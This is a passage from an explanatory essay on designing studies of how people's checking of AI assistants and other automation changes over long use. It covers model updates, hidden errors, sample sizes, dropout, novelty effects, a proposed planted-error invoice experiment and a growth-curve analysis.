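How well a user can judge an updated assistant from her experience with the old version depends on how similar the two versions are. A user who started with no idea how reliable her assistant was, and has since seen 1,000 correct answers and no wrong ones, should estimate its failure rate at about 0.1%. If the new version fails exactly as often as the old one, that estimate should stay the same. If each old answer is only a tenth as informative about the new version as a fresh answer would be, the estimate should rise to about 1%. If the old answers are completely uninformative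 about the new version, it should return to 50%. She usually has no way of knowing which case applies, and she may not have noticed the update.

Anthropic's logs offer some evidence that people do not reassess Claude Code from scratch with each new model. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas a reassessment at each release should have produced jumps. But this measure describes only one turn in a thousand and also depends on which tasks people choose. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

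An update meant to improve the system can also set back trust. The logistics planners in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* found that frequent efforts to improve their software disrupted the growth of trust by making the software harder to understand and control. For example, a planner who has learned that the system always underestimates loading times can add ten minutes to every stop, but once an engineer fixes the fault, the extra ten minutes make the plan worse.

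AI assistants are updated over time, so researchers who count sessions with "the same" assistant may be adding up exposure to several systems. A user's first bad answer after an update may also come from a new fault, in which case her long error-free run with the earlier version does little to explain why she missed the error.

### Many kinds of task

Older automation usually does one job, so its overall record shows how reliable it is at that job. People use a chatbot for many different jobs, such as polishing an email, explaining a contract and planning a diet. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests are easy ones that it always gets right, and 5 are hard ones, such as explaining the contract, that it gets wrong a fifth of the time. On average, it makes one mistake per 100 requests. A user who judges it by that overall rate will expect it to fail on 1% of hard requests, when it actually fails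 on 20%.

Hard requests are also difficult to supervise. In a separate analysis of customers' own software built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The lower figure means that more of the complicated work goes ahead unseen. It doesn't prove that people have grown careless, because, as Anthropic points out, approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

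### Runs that only look free of errors

A driver finds out when a car leaves its lane, but a user may never find out that a chatbot invented a plausible date for a treaty, and may keep repeating it. A user's error-free exposure is *real* if the system has made no mistakes, and *apparent* if it has made some and the user has noticed none.

Users can greatly underestimate how often an assistant is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and its user notices one in 50 of these errors, or about one per thousand answers. After 500 answers, about 61% of such users will have noticed no errors, although they will have received an average of 25 wrong answers each. If one of these users began with no idea how reliable the assistant was and counts every unchallenged answer as correct, she will estimate the error rate at about 0.2%, which is 1/25 of the true rate.

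If a user starts checking an AI assistant's answers less often, she will find fewer errors, and the assistant will seem to have improved. An error such as a wrong date may also never cause her any harm that she can trace to the assistant, so nothing prompts her to check more often again.

Fluent writing makes these errors harder to see. De Jong cites evidence that well-written explanations can make incorrect answers seem credible. De Jong also cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's work but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most participants in that experiment asked once and did not follow up. Hidden errors don't always lead people to rely too much on AI. According to Biswas and colleagues, Lu and Yin found that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too little as well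 as too much.

Programmers can check an AI assistant's work more easily than most users, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that its users' shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who gave an agent the same freedom would get much less feedback on whether she was right to.

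Companies could prompt users to think before accepting an answer. Such prompts have reduced overreliance within single sessions, but de Jong expects the effect to fade as users learn to respond without thinking, as the Tesla drivers learned to respond to a flashing light by briefly touching the wheel.

Usage logs look the same whether the assistant made no errors or the user missed them, because the user accepts the answers in both cases. Researchers could have experts grade a random sample of the answers each user accepted. Among users who had noticed no errors, some would turn out to have received many more wrong answers than others. If the number of wrong answers they received were unrelated to how often they checked, their checking would depend on the errors they noticed rather than on how many the assistant made.

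## What each length of study can measure

If a system fails with the same probability p at every event, the chance that a session of n events contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the clerk's software gets one amount in 10,000 wrong. A session of 20 invoices then has a 0.2% chance of containing an error, so a researcher who waited for natural errors would have to test about 500 people to expect one of them to encounter an error. The clerk approves 8,800 amounts a year, which gives her a 59% chance of encountering at least one error in that time. The most reliable systems in operation fail far less often than one time in 10,000.

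### Raising the failure rate

For nine in ten participants to meet an error by chance within 20 invoices, the software would have to get about 11% of amounts wrong, which is 1,100 times the rate in the example. Planting one error in each person's session requires fewer errors, but the error rate is still 5%.

In the invented example of the clerk, a check takes 5 seconds and a wrong payment wastes 600. At a 5% error rate, each check saves 30 seconds on average, so someone who has learned the rate should keep checking every amount. At one error in 10,000, a check saves an average of 0.06 seconds, far less than the check takes. An experiment at the higher rate can therefore show whether people skip checks they ought to make, but it provides little evidence about people for whom skipping has become reasonable.

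Vigilance research has the same difficulty. Grier, Warm and colleagues write in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that real signals make up 2% to 5% of events in typical laboratory tasks, and that the share may be lower in real work.

Frequent failures also mean that most of the data come from people who already know the system can fail. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of these events when the event was the first in the experiment and 29% when it came later. If each pilot had faced ten events at those rates, the overall average would have been 31%, well below the 48% for the first event.

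That gap came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of first events and 23% of later ones. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both. The first and later events also came from different studies, and more of the first-event studies used a display that shows the route as a tunnel in the sky, which draws pilots' eyes into the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first events outside the window with this display and 33% without it. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because never having considered that something could fail is different from thinking it unlikely.

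### One answer per person

When only the first failure counts, each participant supplies one yes-or-no result. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true detection rates in the two groups, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing it if the difference is real (80% power). If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would catch the failure, n is 82 per group, or 164 people in all.

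Few single-failure studies are that large. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the life-support experiment with 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and an earlier one with groups of 14. The table shows the chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% with groups of various sizes. The formula is approximate and somewhat overstates this chance for the smallest groups.

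| People per group | Where groups of this size occur | Chance of finding the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Earlier life-support experiment | 20% |
| 22 | Each of the four groups in the later one | 30% |
| 44 | The later groups combined in pairs | 54% |
| 82 | None of the life-support experiments | 80% |

In the earlier experiment, three groups worked with aids that did progressively more. The first aid only diagnosed faults, the second also listed the repairs, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students in the first group followed it, as did seven of 14 in the second and five of 14 in the third. Manzey and colleagues concluded that such errors occurred regardless of how much the aid did, but groups of 14 are too small to support that. Groups of that size would have an 80% chance of revealing a fall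 in the detection rate from 80% to about 29%, and a lower chance of revealing a smaller fall. Confirming the gap between seven and five in 14 would take nearly 190 people per group.

Simulator studies with professional pilots are often smaller still. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues point out in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that a well-designed study may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, which is enough to assess routine flying but too few to establish how pilots respond to abnormal events. If 6 out of 10 pilots notice a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 26% to 88%.

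Researchers can learn more from small groups by recording what people do at all the events before the failure. Each student in the groups of 14 gave researchers 18 chances to observe checking but only one to observe a missed failure. Although the groups were too small to compare errors, students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer of the necessary checking steps than the others when a diagnosis was complicated to verify.

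### What counts as a check

The result can depend on whether a researcher counts all useful checks or only the necessary ones. For the clerk, opening the scan is necessary, while looking up what the supplier charged last month is only useful. Over the three blocks with an aid, students in the earlier experiment looked at fewer of the readings that were useful for judging a diagnosis, but they kept looking at about 93.5% of the readings they strictly needed. A researcher would have reported growing complacency after counting every useful reading, but none after counting only the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret the change as students learning to check efficiently.

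Clicks also don't show whether people took in what they opened, but the time spent on each reading can help to show this. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. Records of checking should therefore include the time spent on each reading, although an interruption can also lengthen that time.

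### Who leaves and who never joins

Longer studies can observe more checks and longer runs without failure, but participants drop out. This affects data on late failures most, because only participants who have stayed can encounter a failure in session 40.

Suppose researchers assign 103 people to a late failure and 21 of them leave before it happens. If 49 of the remaining 82 catch it, the detection rate is 60%. If everyone had stayed, the rate would have been between 48% and 68%, depending on how many of the 21 caught it. Researchers can report that range along with the 60%. They can also compare how often those who left and those who stayed checked the automation while both groups were still taking part, and they can pay a bonus for finishing. A few practice sessions before random assignment would let the least committed people leave before they can affect the comparison.

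Some people decline to join a study for reasons that may be related to reliance itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in an experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. It judged the resulting estimate unreliable and thought the refusals probably made the speedup look smaller than it was.

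Such refusals would do more harm to a study of reliance, because the people unwilling to go a day without the tool may be those whose reliance is most worth measuring. Researchers can avoid this by letting everyone keep the automation and randomising when it fails. They can also ask people who decline the long study to do a single session, to see whether those people already check the automation less than those who join.

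Usage logs include people who would never volunteer for a study, but the experienced users in them are only the people who kept using the system, as in the agent logs. Researchers who follow the same accounts over time should also keep the records of people who stop, to see whether those people checked the automation differently from the start.

### Novelty, observers and the last day

People may use a new system more, or pay it more attention, because it is new. Mbelekani and Bengler (2023), in *Systemizing Long-Term Research*, cite an estimate that this novelty effect takes about eight weeks to shrink to a fifth of a standard deviation, or less than 1% of the variation between people. They advise researchers to suspect novelty effects in any study shorter than three months. The estimate comes from research on learning and does not directly measure how often people check automation.

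Discarding the first eight weeks would remove most of the novelty, but also any chance of seeing complacency begin. It would be better to analyse those weeks separately. People can also practise the job by hand beforehand, so that only the automation is new when the study starts. These steps may still miss some of the novelty, because Mbelekani and Bengler describe a delayed form in which owners become curious about a system only after they have had it for some time.

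People who know someone is watching may check more than usual. Researchers can make the important measure less obvious, as Manzey's group did by placing its question about trust in the aid among 17 others about various parts of the system. In a study that lasts for weeks, the software can record every session in the same way from the first day, so that recording becomes routine. If a person also observes, she can come on randomly chosen days, and comparing those days with the rest gives an estimate of her effect.

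The researchers behind the 2026 driving-simulator studies thought that participants might have expected something to happen on the final drive. Grier's group avoided a similar problem within a single session by collecting students' watches and phones and telling them only that the task would last no more than 90 minutes, when it actually lasted 50. For a study of many days, researchers can announce a maximum number of sessions, stop earlier and pay for the full number. Sessions should also continue after the planted failure, so that participants can't learn from one another that the failure comes at the end.

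### Updates and dates

An update partway through a study can change how often a system fails, what its failures look like and how people check it. In a laboratory, researchers can keep one version throughout. A company that has to update its product can release the new version to a random half of users a few weeks early and compare the two groups until the rest receive it. Mbelekani and Bengler point out that people who return to an updated system after a long break may have to learn it again, so the log should also record when each person was away.

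A study's length in months is a poor measure of how much participants used the automation. Metz and colleagues, cited by Mbelekani and Bengler, object that published durations for the phases of driver adaptation partly reflect how long people had the car, and argue that the time they spent using the automation is what matters. They also say the literature doesn't establish how many hours of active driving or how many warnings a study needs. Researchers disagree on what "long-term" means. Some reserve the term for periods of at least six months, but the longitudinal studies of adaptive cruise control that Mbelekani and Bengler list ran for two weeks to two months.

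To separate exposure from calendar time, researchers have to at least count hours and events. They also have to vary either exposure or calendar time while holding the other steady, for example by having some people do the same number of sessions over twice as many weeks.

### A first failure in session 1, 5, 15 or 40

One experiment can combine these remedies. Suppose researchers hire 412 temporary clerks and randomly divide them into four groups of 103, which would leave about 82 in each if a fifth dropped out. Each clerk approves 40 invoices per half-hour session, using software that fills in the amounts. The software replays outputs that the researchers have already checked, so it makes no mistakes except one planted error, where it enters 7,100 instead of 1,700. This error appears in the 1st session for one group, and in the 5th, 15th and 40th for the others.

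The researchers tell everyone that the software is very reliable but not perfect, and that there will be up to 60 sessions, but the study ends after 45. Half of each group works every weekday and reaches session 40 after eight weeks. The other half works every second weekday and takes about 16 weeks. If checking depends on the number of sessions, both halves should follow the same curve when the researchers plot checking against session number. If it depends on elapsed time, the curves should match when plotted against weeks.

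Studies need to control separately for time on task, because a late failure can be harder to catch for reasons that have little to do with trust in the automation. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, found that more people caught a failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. This was true both of people doing three flight tasks at once and of people doing only a simple watching task. A further group, who monitored the flight display without the other tasks, did equally well early and late. Detection also declined during Grier's 50-minute task, in which students inspected pictures of electronic parts without any automation.

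In the invoice experiment, half of each group gets the planted error at the 10th invoice of the session and half at the 30th. The researchers balance the error's position across the two work schedules.

| Session with the first failure | Correct amounts before an error at invoice 10 | Correct amounts before an error at invoice 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 29 |
| 5 | 169 | 189 |
| 15 | 569 | 589 |
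| 40 | 1,569 | 1,589 |

In session 40, the two positions are 15 minutes apart but differ by only about 1% in exposure, so any gap in detection between them must come almost entirely from time on task. In session 1, exposure is three times as high at the later position, so that session can't separate the effect of exposure from that of time on task.

To find out whether people get better at reading awkward scans over 45 sessions, the researchers would also need some clerks to do the job without the software. In the earlier life-support experiment, 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the crucial fault correctly, which showed that the fault was not too difficult to diagnose.

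Such experiments are rare because they take so much of participants' time. Even without that extra group, 412 people doing 45 half-hour sessions would work for up to 9,270 hours, compared with 206 hours if each came once. The groups are large enough for only one main comparison, such as session 5 against session 40, which the researchers should choose in advance. Testing all six pairs of groups at one-sixth of the usual 5% threshold would require about 126 people per group after dropout.

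### Fitting a curve to each person

Every session also shows which scans people open. A *mixed-effects growth model* describes how this changes, using average effects that everyone shares and individual deviations from them. One suitable version is

ln[π/(1 − π)] = β₀ + uᵢ + β₁/j + (β₂ + vᵢ)·(j − 1) + F·(β₃ + β₄/d) + β₅·m

Here π is the probability that person i opens a particular scan in session j. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

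| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ + uᵢ | the average level of checking, plus how much more or less person i checks |
| β₁/j | an early change that fades: nine-tenths of it has gone by session 10 |
| (β₂ + vᵢ)·(j − 1) | steady drift per session, on average and for person i |
| F·(β₃ + β₄/d) | the effect of having met the failure: a lasting part and a part that fades |
| β₅·m | time on task, where m is minutes since the session began |

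F is 0 through the session in which the failure occurs and 1 afterward, and d is the number of sessions since the failure. The analysis leaves out later invoices in the session with the failure, because people may still be reacting to it.

Randomizing when the failure occurs makes it possible to estimate its effect from the failure terms. By session 10, two groups have experienced the failure and two haven't, but all four have worked the same number of sessions on the same schedules. If the groups that experienced the failure check more, the failure is the likely cause. The individual slopes vᵢ matter because a flat average can hide a few people whose checking is falling sharply, as it did among the life-support students in the daytime session.

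The explanations of long-term reliance lead to different results:

| Explanation | Checking before any failure | Share who catch the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | falls early (β₁ above 0), then levels off (β₂ near 0) | may fall from session 1 to 5, then stays about the same |
| Continued drift | keeps falling (β₂ below 0) | still lower in session 40 than in session 15 |
| Change driven by events | flat (β₁ and β₂ near 0), then rises after the failure (β₃ or β₄ above 0) | about the same in all four sessions |

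A rise after the failure is also compatible with a plateau or with drift. What distinguishes the event explanation is that little happens beforehand.

A small or noisy study can produce a β₂ that does not differ significantly from zero even without a plateau, so that result alone does not establish one. Suppose someone opens 80% of scans in session 5. Leaving aside the early change, her rate would fall to 58% by session 40 if β₂ were −0.03, but only to 77% if it were −0.005. If the researchers decide beforehand that a change of three percentage points is too small to matter, they can claim a plateau when the whole confidence interval for β₂ lies between −0.005 and 0.005.

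Another possible result is that people open as many scans in session 40 as in session 5 but catch the error less often. That would mean they still look at the scans but no longer take in what they see. The time they spend on each scan would help to confirm this.

Even this experiment has limits. Only one group, of about 82 people, goes past session 15 without seeing a failure, so all the evidence about long error-free use comes from that group. Over 40 sessions, a power law with a slow learning rate would look much like steady drift. The longest run of correct amounts, 1,589, is just over a third of what the clerk sees in six months. Temporary staff in a study also don't have to explain a wrong payment to their manager. An employer could make the experiment more like real work by planting the errors in its own software, as long as someone stopped the payments before they went out.

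### Choosing a design

Few researchers could afford all this, and many questions don't require it. The table shows how well the common designs answer four of them.

| Design | When does checking start to fall? | What causes the change? | What happens over months? | How do people respond to a rare failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | Good, if it happens within minutes or hours | Good, because researchers can assign conditions at random | Can't show | Only after a short error-free run, and only with large groups |
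| Repeated sessions | Good over days or weeks | Good, if failures come at random times and the analysis separates time on task | Partial, up to the length of the study | Good after longer runs, if enough people stay |
| Field trial | Good, if recording starts with first use and counts hours of use | Weak, unless researchers randomise something such as training | Good, if people stay and the system doesn't change | Poor, because failures are rare and often too dangerous to plant |
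| Usage log | Good for recorded actions, if it follows each account from the start | Weak, unless the company randomises a feature | Good for recorded actions, if the analysis keeps people who leave | Possible with many users, if experts grade a sample of outputs |
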